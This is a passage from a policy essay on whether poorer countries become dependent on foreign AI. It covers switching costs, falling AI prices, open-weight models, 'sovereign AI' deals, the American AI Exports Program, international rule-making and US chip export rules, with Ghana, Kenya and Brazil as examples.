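Switching providers could become harder as AI does more of the work. An agent that has spent two years in a ministry may have stored notes on its procedures and learned to use a dozen of its systems, and a replacement would have to start again. All four leading companies are also American, so switching among them can protect the ministry against a price increase by one of them, but not against a US government decision that binds them all.

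Local companies probably have their best chance in applications. A developer in Accra is more likely to know which drugs Ghanaian clinics stock and which forms the ministry requires. Nobody seems to have published reliable figures on who owns AI applications in each region. The cost of switching, even from donated software, depends largely on whether the customer can export its records in a format that other software can read.

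### Better terms of trade

Imported AI is getting cheaper, whereas Prebisch complained that poorer countries' exports bought fewer and fewer imports. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost $13 last year costs $1 today and will cost about 8 cents next year.

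If the price of coffee stays the same, a sack of it now buys thirteen times as much of this AI as it did a year ago. Even if the price halved, it would buy more than six times as much. In Prebisch's figures, the price of raw materials fell by less than 1 percent a year relative to manufactures, so for the share of a country's imports that is AI, the gain is much larger than the loss he was worried about.

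The 13-fold figure is approximate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about threefold on another. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that companies may also train their models to do well on popular tests. One reader of Roodman and Bye commented that AI companies have been making large losses, so investors may be subsidizing part of the price drop. If they stopped, prices could rise again.

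A critic can accept all this and reply that suppliers make their money on the newest models. The cost of a given score falls by 66 percent a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reaches it, but by only 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may be able to charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A customer who always wants the newest model would pay that premium repeatedly. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of running frontier models was rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year.

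How much this matters depends on what the customer wants AI for. Translating a vaccination leaflet into Twi takes a fixed level of skill, so once a model can do it, a health ministry gets the full benefit of falling prices. But a Ghanaian bank needs a model about as good as the ones hackers use against it, and a software company in Accra needs one about as good as those its foreign competitors use. Both have to keep buying models near the frontier, where low prices are much less common.

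Suppliers can also profit from what people use with the model, such as cloud storage. If the price of an answer falls 13-fold and the ministry therefore asks for 20 times as many, its bill rises by about half. This isn't a loss in Prebisch's sense, because the ministry gets far more for its money, but the ministry does rely on the supplier more than before. The Hindustan Times article adds that cheap AI does little for an economy without the skilled people, infrastructure and institutions to use it. Countries that lack these may gain much less than one would expect from the price figures.

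### Open-weight models as an exit

Whether open-weight models are a realistic way out for Ghana's ministry depends on how good they are and what it takes to run them.

Small open-weight models need little hardware. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a compressed model of about 40 billion weights, at half a byte each. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that ran on such cards were a year or less behind the frontier. The largest open-weight models are closer, usually some months behind, but they can have a trillion weights. A model that size takes up at least 500 gigabytes, so it needs a server with about eight data-centre chips, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars. A ministry or a large university could afford one, but most clinics couldn't. Clinics could instead rent the model from any company that hosts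 it, and they could switch easily because many companies can host the same weights.

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot make most of the best open-weight models, though American companies and France's Mistral release some too. Stanford HAI reports that open models briefly caught up with closed ones in 2024 and fell behind again in 2025. In March 2026 DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. At that gap, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 percent of the time. The gap is probably wider on long and difficult tasks than in the short conversations that people vote on.

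An open-weight model may also cost more to run than a closed one. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the frontier companies less than they seem to, because those companies also keep making any given level of performance cheaper. OpenAI, for example, released a model that matched its own o3 for a tiny fraction of the price. A ministry's own server would also sit idle at night, while a large provider can fill its machines with work from other time zones.

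But an alternative can be useful to the ministry even if it never switches. If it keeps a tested open-weight model on a local server, losing its American provider would set it back by perhaps a year, and the nurses would still get answers. This limits how badly any foreign company could treat the ministry.

This way out stays as good only if someone keeps publishing new weights. Journalists reported in July 2026 that China was considering limits on releasing its best models. If it imposed them, people could keep the copies they had already downloaded, but those copies would fall further behind the frontier every month. A country that had relied on Chinese models to escape American power would then depend on Beijing for access to newer ones.

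### Sovereignty for sale

Many governments want "sovereign AI", meaning AI under their own control, and foreign companies now sell it to them. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) describe offers of "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models. They worry that the sellers will decide what "sovereign" means.

They use an older distinction between four kinds of sovereignty. A state may be able to control what crosses its borders, exercise effective authority at home, keep outsiders out of its decisions, or have other states recognise it as an equal. A state that gains one of these doesn't automatically gain the rest. A cloud service that keeps all its data inside Ghana would give the government more control over what crosses the border, but if an American company owned the service, an American court might still order it to hand over the data.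 Rich countries have this problem too. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement, although he said this had not happened.

Sovereign AI also has cultural aims. Yew and colleagues report that South Koreans pushed for national models partly because GPT-4 had described the ownership of the Dokdo islands, which South Korea controls, as disputed with Japan. A national model could give the government's answer instead. This would increase the state's control, but it is doubtful that citizens would be better off with a model that always gives their government's position. The case for better language coverage is stronger. Singapore's SEA-LION models outperformed leading corporate models on Indonesian languages, and their makers kept costs down by building later versions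 on open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

Yew and colleagues compare sovereign AI deals to the concessions that gave Western companies exclusive rights to Middle Eastern oil in the twentieth century. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to buy a resource, while AI companies come to sell one. But they think a sale can still hide extraction, for example if the seller gets valuable data from it. They recommend measuring how much technology the buyer actually receives.

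In one way, countries that buy AI are in a weaker position than the oil states were. Oil states that nationalised their oilfields still had the oil, even if they struggled to find engineers and customers. If a government seized a foreign company's data centre, the chips would lose most of their value within a few years, and it would need the same foreigners to replace them.

### The American package

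The American programme for exporting AI packages, which the Fudan scholar cited, rests on Executive Order 14320 of July 2025. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) says that each package must include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Hardware is presumed to meet the American-content requirement if at least 51 percent of its value is American. Americans must own at least 51 percent of the company behind the model, and no key layer may include Chinese technology. The order states that the United States wants to reduce "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The American government evidently agrees, then, that imported AI can make a country dependent, at least when it comes from China.

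The Fudan scholar's figure of 78 applications is correct and matches the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), which the Commerce Department issued on 6 July. But these applications came from groups of companies seeking government support, and they don't show that any foreign country had bought a package. In November the department chose 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* notes that selection brings government support, not an export contract.

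American diplomats will offer foreign buyers what the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* calls a "menu" of packages. The chosen groups get help from American officials, priority for government financing and faster reviews of export licences. Faster reviews could matter a great deal in Brazil or Indonesia, where the November licence rule applies. Because the same department that can delay chips there also promotes packages that get quicker treatment, a buyer has some reason to choose a package even if it would rather pick each part separately.

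Buying a package can also make it harder for a country to switch suppliers later. Salesforce's package, for example, combines its own cloud architecture, data management and AI agents, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). It can also use other companies' models, so a customer should be able to change models fairly easily, but replacing the underlying cloud would be much harder. On 30 November, the government opened a second route that lets companies propose a single deal with only the layers the customer wants. A country that insists on such a deal can avoid some of the lock-in.

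The American AI Exports Program may change very little. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could become a way to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. It may even help buyers by increasing competition. Proposals have a stronger chance if they compete with Chinese suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, and Huawei has been expanding in Latin America. India got better terms from the computer industry once IBM had serious competitors, and a government courted by both the United States and China should be able to ask for training, local jobs and an exit clause.

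### Adopt or build

Many development economists think poorer countries should worry less about who makes AI and more about using it. David Grigorian makes this case in the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026). Many governments in poorer countries are already deep in debt, and they often don't know what an AI industrial policy will cost. They can still benefit from AI by governing better and by making it easier for businesses to use it productively.

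Poorer countries have a very strong case for buying frontier models rather than building their own. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a year's spending would equal nearly a third of Kenya's GDP. Most countries that became rich also did so largely by using technology invented elsewhere, and few people think a country should have waited to install electric lights until it could make its own turbines.

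The objection, long used to justify protecting new industries, is that a country that only adopts foreign AI may never learn to do anything else. South Korea avoided this outcome by learning from the foreign technology it licensed. If Ghana's ministry rents a finished service for ten years, it may end up with no one who can run a model, judge whether a contract is fair or notice that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in Twi. It would also have very little bargaining power.

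But the falling price of AI makes protection unusually expensive. Brazil's protected computers could cost two or three times the American price. If the cost of a given AI ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, a local provider only three to five months behind on cost would have to charge two to three times as much as the leaders, and one a year behind would have to charge 13 times as much. The hospitals and businesses that had to buy from it would pay the difference.

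A government that wants domestic capability would do better to pay for it directly than to keep cheaper models out. It could train engineers, fund recordings in neglected languages and have a university run an open-weight model, while everyone else can still buy whatever works best. Singapore's SEA-LION project did something like this. Singapore is rich, but adapting an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch, and the people who do it learn skills they can use with any supplier. Grigorian's worry about hidden costs still applies to more ambitious plans, especially a national data centre that may stand half empty.

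### Applying the four tests

Chips and cloud services clearly meet the test of asymmetry, because Ghana would suffer badly if it lost either and the companies would hardly notice losing Ghana. For models, the answer depends on who cuts off access. The ministry could replace a single company within weeks. If the US government stopped all American companies from serving the ministry, it would have to fall back on open-weight or Chinese models, which would hurt, though much less than having no AI.

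The evidence that foreign suppliers shape a country's choices is strongest for chips. American export licences affect who can build a large data centre in Brazil, and the threat of penalties gives other governments a reason to police their own companies as Washington wants. Cloud companies may influence which skills people learn, as Microsoft did in South African schools. There is less evidence that buying a model forces a country to change what it produces.

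It is hard to show that buying AI is harmful in itself, because importing a cheap and capable model looks like a good deal compared with using no AI or paying several times as much for a protected local model. It is easier to show harm from the terms of the purchase. A government is worse off than it needed to be if it signs a cloud contract that is expensive to leave when it could have had one with the protections that European customers get. The chip licences do harm if they delay a Brazilian company's project.

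Dependence on cloud services also reinforces itself, because an agency that stores more records and trains more staff on one system every year will find it harder to move. Dependence on models mostly doesn't so far. Four companies were almost level in March 2026, whereas the leader's competitors should be falling behind if, as Kwet argues, data from users gives it an advantage that keeps growing. Agents that remember their work could make models much more like cloud services. A ministry can guard against this by signing only contracts that let it own the agent's notes and give them to a competitor's agent.

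## Are poorer countries rule-takers?

Every country lives under some rules that foreigners wrote. Norway is a rule-taker, though it is one of the richest countries in the world. It adopts much of the EU's law on trade and business without a vote on it, because Norwegian companies want to sell freely to their neighbours. It could leave the arrangement, but its economy would suffer.

A country is a rule-taker under a particular rule if the rule affects it, it had no effective say in making the rule, and the rule is hard for it to escape. A declaration that changes nobody's behaviour doesn't make a country a rule-taker. Neither does a treaty the country helped to shape, nor the terms of an AI service that its users could leave within a week for an equally good one.

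A government needs more than attendance to have an effective say. It has a seat if it may attend the negotiations, a voice if it can make proposals, and influence if the final text is different because of it. Cameroon and Ghana joined the Council of Europe's AI committee as observers in 2025, but according to Schwab and colleagues the committee's treaty was already open for signature by then. A party can also have influence without a seat. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk, and the final AI Act didn't, though others wanted the same thing. Most of the evidence about AI rules covers only seats, while establishing influence requires comparing drafts and finding out who asked for what.

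### Who took part in the negotiations

The best-known count of which countries take part in international AI initiatives comes from a 2024 report by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General. It covers seven initiatives, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118, most of them in the Global South, had taken part in none of the seven, and only seven states had taken part in all of them.

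Those seven were the G7 members, and no other country could have got the full score because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The count also left out the UN's own work, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. The figure of 118 is more informative, although a country doesn't lose much by missing a summit that produces only a statement.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a more serious case because it is the only binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American, the rest were rich, and none came from Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia.

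An African government that stays out of the convention has no obligations under it. The convention also covers AI in general and adds no duties for the most capable models. African governments were absent, but so far the convention hasn't made them rule-takers. That could change if lenders or trading partners come to expect everyone to follow it.

### More seats in 2026

Poorer countries gained many more seats in international AI forums in 2026. The New Delhi AI summit in February was the first in its series to be held in the Global South, and about ninety countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration. That month, the UN General Assembly appointed forty experts to a new scientific panel on AI, over US opposition. No more than two may come from any one country. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state, took place in Geneva in July.

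None of these can bind a developer. The New Delhi Declaration is voluntary, the panel summarises research without prescribing policies, and the Dialogue is a place for discussion.

Civil society groups went to the Dialogue with much larger ambitions. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance complained that the many summits on AI had failed to deal with the core problems. They wanted governments to end "AI extractivism", hold companies accountable throughout the data and AI supply chain, agree on fair international rules for data, and invest in public compute that the whole world could use. They also wanted international cooperation on AI to follow the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which comes from climate treaties and means that every country must act but rich ones must do more.

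Most of these demands concern money and accountability, so a government could speak at every session in Geneva and still get none of them. The climate principle would change who pays for public compute more than it would change frontier rules. It would presumably put the heaviest duties on the countries that host frontier developers, and the EU and California already put their duties on the developers themselves.

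The White House accord of September 2026 was between the US government and six American companies. No other government took part, not even an American ally. The accord is also voluntary, but outside auditors and new internal controls at those companies could change the models that people use everywhere. Participation widened in 2026 mainly where the texts were weakest. A health ministry in Ghana, for example, had more say over the New Delhi Declaration than over the accord, but the accord is much more likely to affect the model its nurses use.

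But the accord doesn't require anything of Ghana. If the auditors find a dangerous flaw and the company fixes it, Ghanaians will benefit from a rule they had no part in making and don't pay for.

### Copying European law

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the Brussels effect. Companies that must follow a European rule may find it cheaper to follow it everywhere, and foreign governments may copy the rule into their own law.

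European data protection law spread in both ways. Governments had a strong reason to copy it, because the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose laws it considers adequate, such as Argentina and Uruguay. The AI Act has no close equivalent to this reward.

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, nevertheless argue that the AI Act compels poorer countries to follow frameworks that often overlook their priorities. They describe a cycle of dependency and exclusion. Rich countries have most of the compute, the leading universities and the large companies, so they also dominate the writing of standards. Talented researchers from poorer countries move abroad, leaving fewer people at home to build AI or argue about its rules. The critics they cite also worry that European-style laws won't suit local conditions, or will require more enforcement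 than a poorer state can manage.

The cycle is plausible, but there isn't much evidence that countries are copying the frontier part of European law. Schwab and colleagues found that other jurisdictions have borrowed the AI Act's category of high-risk systems, which depends on what people use the AI for, but none has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. South Korea has binding rules for powerful models, but it set its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model is risky, and added two conditions. A Chilean bill follows the AI Act closely, but academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at the hearings, and it has stalled.

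The African Union's 2024 AI strategy also differs from European law, although it shares some of the AI Act's language. The AI Act sorts systems by how risky they are, while the African strategy sorts the risks themselves into four groups: environmental harm; faults such as bias and weak data protection; wider problems such as unemployment; and threats to African values. Okolo and Raji attribute the emphasis on the environment to Africa's experience with mining and oil spills. They treat the strategy, together with about thirteen national strategies and draft policies, as a trend in the other direction. So "compels" is too strong a word for Europe's influence here, since African governments have borrowed what they found useful and written the rest themselves.

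The commercial side of the Brussels effect may be weaker for AI too. Schwab and colleagues review an argument that data protection law made companies rebuild the systems that store and process data, and that running a second, laxer system for customers elsewhere was not worthwhile. Unless the law requires a change to the model itself, an AI company can offer the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, which would leave Kenyan customers with less information than German ones.

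European law binds exporters in poorer countries, as it does those in richer countries outside the EU. A company in Nairobi or Toronto that sells hiring software to German employers has to follow the AI Act, had no say in it, and can avoid it only by giving up its German customers.

### Company terms

A company's terms of use can affect more people than most treaties do. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Start-ups in both Lagos and Lyon have to accept this or use another model. They usually have alternatives, because several companies sell good models and anyone can download an open-weight one.

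This is less true of the newest abilities. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht recounts that Anthropic's first list of users for its Mythos model included no firm or government outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to add some, the US government intervened, citing security and a shortage of compute. OpenAI soon limited access to a frontier cybersecurity model too. A foreign bank that wanted the best available help against hackers couldn't get it by changing suppliers, so it was fully a rule-taker. It also had to deal with the US government, with which it had no contract.

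### Trade and investment treaties

Trade agreements can limit what governments can demand of foreign technology companies. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each of them from requiring access to a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling software. A regulator may still ask for the code in a specific investigation. Mexico could therefore investigate an AI product that had caused harm, but it would struggle to justify inspecting the code of every foreign product before sale. It isn't clear whether the clause protects a model's weights, since they aren't source code in the ordinary sense.

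Mexico took part in those negotiations and probably had some influence. But it sends about four-fifths of its exports to the United States, so it was in a poor position to refuse a clause that the US government wanted, and leaving the agreement now would be very expensive.

Governments also give up digital policies under pressure during trade talks. In June 2025 Canada cancelled a tax on large technology companies two days after President Trump broke off negotiations over it. India had abolished a 6 percent tax on online advertising a few months earlier, while it was trying to avoid American tariffs. Both of these were taxes, but an AI rule that was expensive for American companies could meet the same response. The Canadian case also shows that rich countries can back down.

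Legal scholars in the school called Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) think such outcomes are built into international law. They argue that it developed alongside colonialism and still sustains the hierarchies colonialism created, despite its claim to neutrality. In *TWAILing AI Governance*, Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) apply this view to AI, comparing imported AI rules to the legal codes that colonial powers transplanted to their colonies. They also argue that international law makes it easy for data to leave poorer countries and hard for those countries to assert control over it.

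One of Effoduh and Mudeyi's main examples is the investment treaty, which lets a foreign company take a government to international arbitration if it thinks a new law has unfairly damaged its investment. They say these treaties prevent countries from passing laws that could reduce foreign companies' profits, such as data protection laws.

Investment treaties do not always stop a country from regulating foreign companies. The tobacco company Philip Morris used one to challenge Uruguay's cigarette-packaging rules in 2010, and Uruguay won in 2016 without changing them. But the case took six years, and Uruguay had financial help from an American foundation. A small country that expected to fight alone might well drop a law that it would have won the right to keep. Countries can leave these treaties, but the obligations can last for years afterward. India began ending dozens of them in 2016, and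 many protect existing investments for ten years or more after they end.

Effoduh and Mudeyi also object that Africans had little part in writing the AI Act or the OECD's principles. The objection is weaker against the AI Act, because the European Parliament answers to European voters, and nobody expects Kenya's parliament to consult Germans about a Kenyan law. The OECD's principles set out how AI should develop everywhere, though no African country has to follow them.

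Effoduh and Mudeyi want international law to recognise countries' sovereignty over their data, African states to cooperate more on AI, and lawyers to stop treating technology as neutral. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, set four tests of a fair AI economy: who has a voice in standards, who benefits, who bears the burdens, and whether poorer countries gain skills and infrastructure. They argue that helping poorer countries is a duty rather than charity, because the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires states to cooperate. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so the government with the most power over frontier AI isn't bound by it.

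### What twenty jurisdictions have written

The best evidence on whether other governments can make their own rules comes from the survey by Schwab and colleagues. It covers nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer, and includes Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa alongside rich countries such as Japan and Canada. The researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026. They recorded every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas:

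- assessing risks that could seriously harm a whole sector or society
- testing models and checking what developers claim about them
- banning dangerous uses or abilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

The twenty jurisdictions had 382 provisions in 101 documents, so these governments are not passive. But only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, were in binding law. The EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of those 85, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own. South Africa had no provisions of any kind after it withdrew a draft policy in April.

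Very few of the binding provisions apply to the companies that build the models. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, six are in binding law. Only the EU and South Korea legally require developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues say in their abstract that only the EU does, but their detailed findings include such a requirement in South Korea's 2025 AI law. Only the EU legally requires developers to report serious incidents.

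Most governments regulate organisations they can already reach, such as banks, hospitals, online platforms and their own agencies. A regulator in Nairobi can fine a local hospital for using a model carelessly, but it would struggle to make a Californian company test the model first. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit.

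This supports the claim that poorer countries are rule-takers, but not the idea that only they are. Japan and Canada have no more legal power over a frontier developer than Kenya does. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted the only laws outside the EU that would require developers to assess risks, test models and report incidents. None has passed. If Kenya's bill passes, a developer might leave the Kenyan market rather than comply.

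Schwab and colleagues chose their sample for variety, so their percentages don't describe the world as a whole. They also counted what documents require, not what companies do, and even a weak document can change company behavior. A Chilean expert told them that the national consumer agency had issued a recommendation on AI transparency, which companies at first resisted. Chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI.

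### The case against trying to govern the frontier from outside

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that countries without frontier developers should mostly stop trying to influence how the United States and China develop AI. His advice is for AI safety campaigners in "middle powers", by which he mainly means rich countries such as those in Europe.

Leicht argues that the Brussels effect works best when few people are paying attention. Officials can then agree on technical rules, and companies get used to following them before anyone powerful objects. AI is now a major political issue, and the American government watches closely for foreign rules that bind its companies. If a European rule seriously burdened an American company, the company could ask Washington for help, and Europe would have to worry about retaliation. Leicht expects even less from the UN, since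 he doesn't see the US government letting other countries dictate its AI policy.

He also argues that a country has limited leverage over the United States, and if it uses this to try to shape frontier regulation for the world's benefit, it has less for its own needs. He wants these countries to work on what they can control, such as defending themselves against AI-enabled crime and protecting their workers. Leicht and Ball (2026) add in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

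Leicht made his argument about Europe in January 2026, before the Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. It has had that power since August, but he was predicting what would happen when an order becomes expensive for an American company, and a few months are too short to test that. The Canadian tax supports his argument. But American companies still want European customers, and he concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is a very effective way to carry out the law.

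Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these governments have already made the change he recommends, because their rules apply mainly to the use of AI. They think the quickest improvement would be to give national evaluation bodies some power to act on their findings. This wouldn't require influence over Washington. Kenya's government, for example, would be making its own rule if it refused to buy a model that failed a published test.

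Leicht's essay on the permanent periphery describes the opposite temptation, breaking away from American AI. A government might begin by buying only domestic models. These are worse, so the companies that must use them become less competitive and ask for protection too. The protected part of the economy grows, and reopening it becomes more painful every year. The country might still get richer, but it would fall further behind countries that use frontier AI, until it had little to offer them and no say in what they did.

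This resembles dependency theory in reverse. Dos Santos and Marini thought a country's ties to the core reproduced its weakness, while Leicht thinks cutting those ties would do so. Both describe a trap that gets harder to leave. Brazil's protection of its computer industry fits Leicht's account fairly well, but South Korea's experience doesn't. He replies that South Korea was growing faster than the rest of the world when it protected its industries, whereas today's middle powers are ageing and anxious.

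Leicht's own evidence complicates his case in *Import Imperatives* for importing frontier systems. If Washington can keep foreigners off the list for Mythos, a country that relies on imports can fall behind without making any protectionist mistake. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that reliance on American or Chinese AI could leave a country formally sovereign but limit its choices in everything from industry to defence. Leicht still favours imports, but he doesn't think a customer should simply trust the seller. In an interview with Reed for 80,000 Hours, he proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models together, for about $500 billion over four years. The blogger guywj replied in *The Future's Not Set* that setting the bar so high could amount to a case for doing nothing.

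There are cheaper options. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* suggests that a country could specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with the US or China, share sovereignty with other countries or use AI from several sources. Forethought recommends that middle powers insist on the same commercial terms as American companies while they still have the economic strength to do so.

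Much of this advice is of limited use to poorer countries. The $500 billion project would cost nearly four times Kenya's annual GDP. Leicht says that low- and middle-income countries face a different problem, since they usually have few strategic assets to misuse. A Nigerian official might add that Nigeria first needs to be included in the negotiations. Sharing sovereignty and using several suppliers are the most realistic of these options for such countries. The African Union could, for instance, agree on one set of tests that a model must pass before any member's government buys it.

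### When rule-taking amounts to dependency

American chip licences and some trade and investment treaties come closest to passing the four tests. The asymmetry is clear, since Mexico would lose far more than the United States if their trade agreement ended. These rules also restrict domestic choices by affecting who can build a data centre or what a regulator may inspect. Countries can sometimes get better terms. For example, India's newer model investment treaty requires a foreign company to spend five years in Indian courts before it can go to arbitration. Trade agreements can also reinforce themselves, as companies build factories that make sense only if the agreement lasts. Chip licences seem less likely to do this, because they give buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

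Copied laws look much less like dependency. A parliament that borrows a European definition can amend it whenever it likes. Copying a law does harm if the country can't enforce it and could have written a simpler one, but it may also save a small ministry years of work. Lawyers and officials get used to a borrowed law, which makes it somewhat harder to replace, though this is true of any law.

The duties that the EU and California place on frontier developers affect people in poorer countries who had no say in them. So far there is little evidence that these duties leave those people worse off than they would be with untested models. The duties would do harm if they made the models less useful in poorer countries or gave companies a reason to stop serving people there.

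## The argument that safety rules deepen dependence

Poorer countries would depend on foreign AI even if nobody had written any safety rules. Critics who think the rules make this worse need an argument with four premises:

1. Frontier rules restrict who may build, hold or use the most capable AI systems.
2. The burden falls hardest on countries without frontier developers.
3. The rules take away something that would have made those countries less dependent, such as a chance to learn, a substitute or bargaining power.
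4. The rules go further, or last longer, than safety requires.

If the first three claims are true, the rules deepen dependence. The fourth claim adds that safety doesn't excuse this. Someone could accept the first three and still support the rules, just as many people support limits on selling uranium enrichment equipment even though those limits leave some countries reliant on foreign nuclear fuel.

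This argument is a reconstruction, because few critics combine all four premises. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) defend the first two in *Sovereign by necessity*. They argue that access to frontier models is now a privilege that the producer states grant and can withdraw within days, and that nearly every other state is exposed. The Brazilian economist Igor Lucena believes the third premise is true of his own country. Okolo and Raji write of "technological colonialism", but their complaint is different because they mainly blame the concentration of AI investment in a few countries.

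*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) comes closest to making the whole argument. Gupta and Reddie think American policy wrongly treats the computing power used to train a model as a measure of its danger. They argue that this policy rations access by wealth and alliances, and that for the Global South it amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment", because countries that can't build AI have to rent it. They also argue that the United States has never defined the harm it wants to prevent clearly enough to test whether a rule prevents it. But their main concern is that the rules fail to protect Americans. They discuss the Global South only briefly and don't name a country that would have built something if the rules had allowed it.

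Rules could deepen dependence through controls on chips and model weights, vetted access, limits on open-weight release, safety testing, or the choice of which harms to prevent. The argument is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### Chips and weights

The most ambitious rule of this kind, the AI Diffusion Rule, was never enforced. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It sorted the world into three tiers, which Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes. Companies from the United States and eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while companies from countries under a US arms embargo could buy practically none. The middle tier covered all other countries, including every African and Latin American country that wasn't under an embargo.

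The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, gave each middle-tier country an allowance of processing power for 2025 to 2027. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a conversion of this allowance to roughly 49,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski describe 100,000 chips as the normal size of a frontier cluster in 2026. A country's three-year allowance would therefore have covered about half of one such cluster, or less if the cluster used newer chips.

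Data-centre companies from the middle tier could apply for a separate allowance. BIS set this allowance about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. American companies with a similar status could put at most 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. So the rule's designers meant to keep frontier training in a handful of countries.

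They also restricted the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. American and allied companies could keep such weights in secure data centres abroad, but BIS would normally have refused a middle-tier company its own copy. An Indonesian bank could have used the model over the internet without holding the weights, the kind of renting Gupta and Reddie object to.

The rule clearly satisfies the first premise but fits the second less well. France and Japan have no frontier developers, yet they were in the top tier, while Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO and the EU were in the middle one. The rule separated close allies from everyone else. Still, no country in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or South-East Asia was in the top tier.

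Most poor countries would never have reached their limit of 49,000 chips, which would cost more than $1.2 billion at $25,000 each. Any buyer in the middle tier could also have imported the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, far more than most universities can afford. *The case for undoing Biden's AI diffusion*, published by From the New World, objects that limits on chips and weights would slow the trial and error needed to adapt models to users in Nairobi, Jakarta or Bogotá. But 1,700 chips are plenty for adapting a model, and companies with closed models rarely give customers the weights anyway.

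The limits would have mattered more in India, Brazil and Malaysia. A critic can reply that these are the countries with a realistic chance of building an AI industry, and that their neighbours might have bought from them. This is a good reply, and it fits the dependency theorists' concern with what a country could become.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. BIS (2025) said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The rule therefore didn't make anyone more dependent, but the episode shows what American officials were willing to do.

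Under its successor, the November 2026 rule now in force, BIS decides case by case whether Brazil and four other named countries may receive advanced chips. One consideration is how far the country's authorities cooperate with the United States, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). Lucena warned in Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil* that without the best chips Brazil could develop only AI of low or medium complexity. That would be a serious loss of learning, but only if BIS rejects many applications. The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) noted that nobody yet knew how many shipments the rule would affect. About forty other countries already needed licences for such chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

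The rule's effect on bargaining power is clearer. It limits the computing power that operators can rent to Chinese companies to the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips, which is low enough that a Brazilian operator may have to choose between American chips and large Chinese customers. That makes it harder to play suppliers off against each other, as India once did with IBM.

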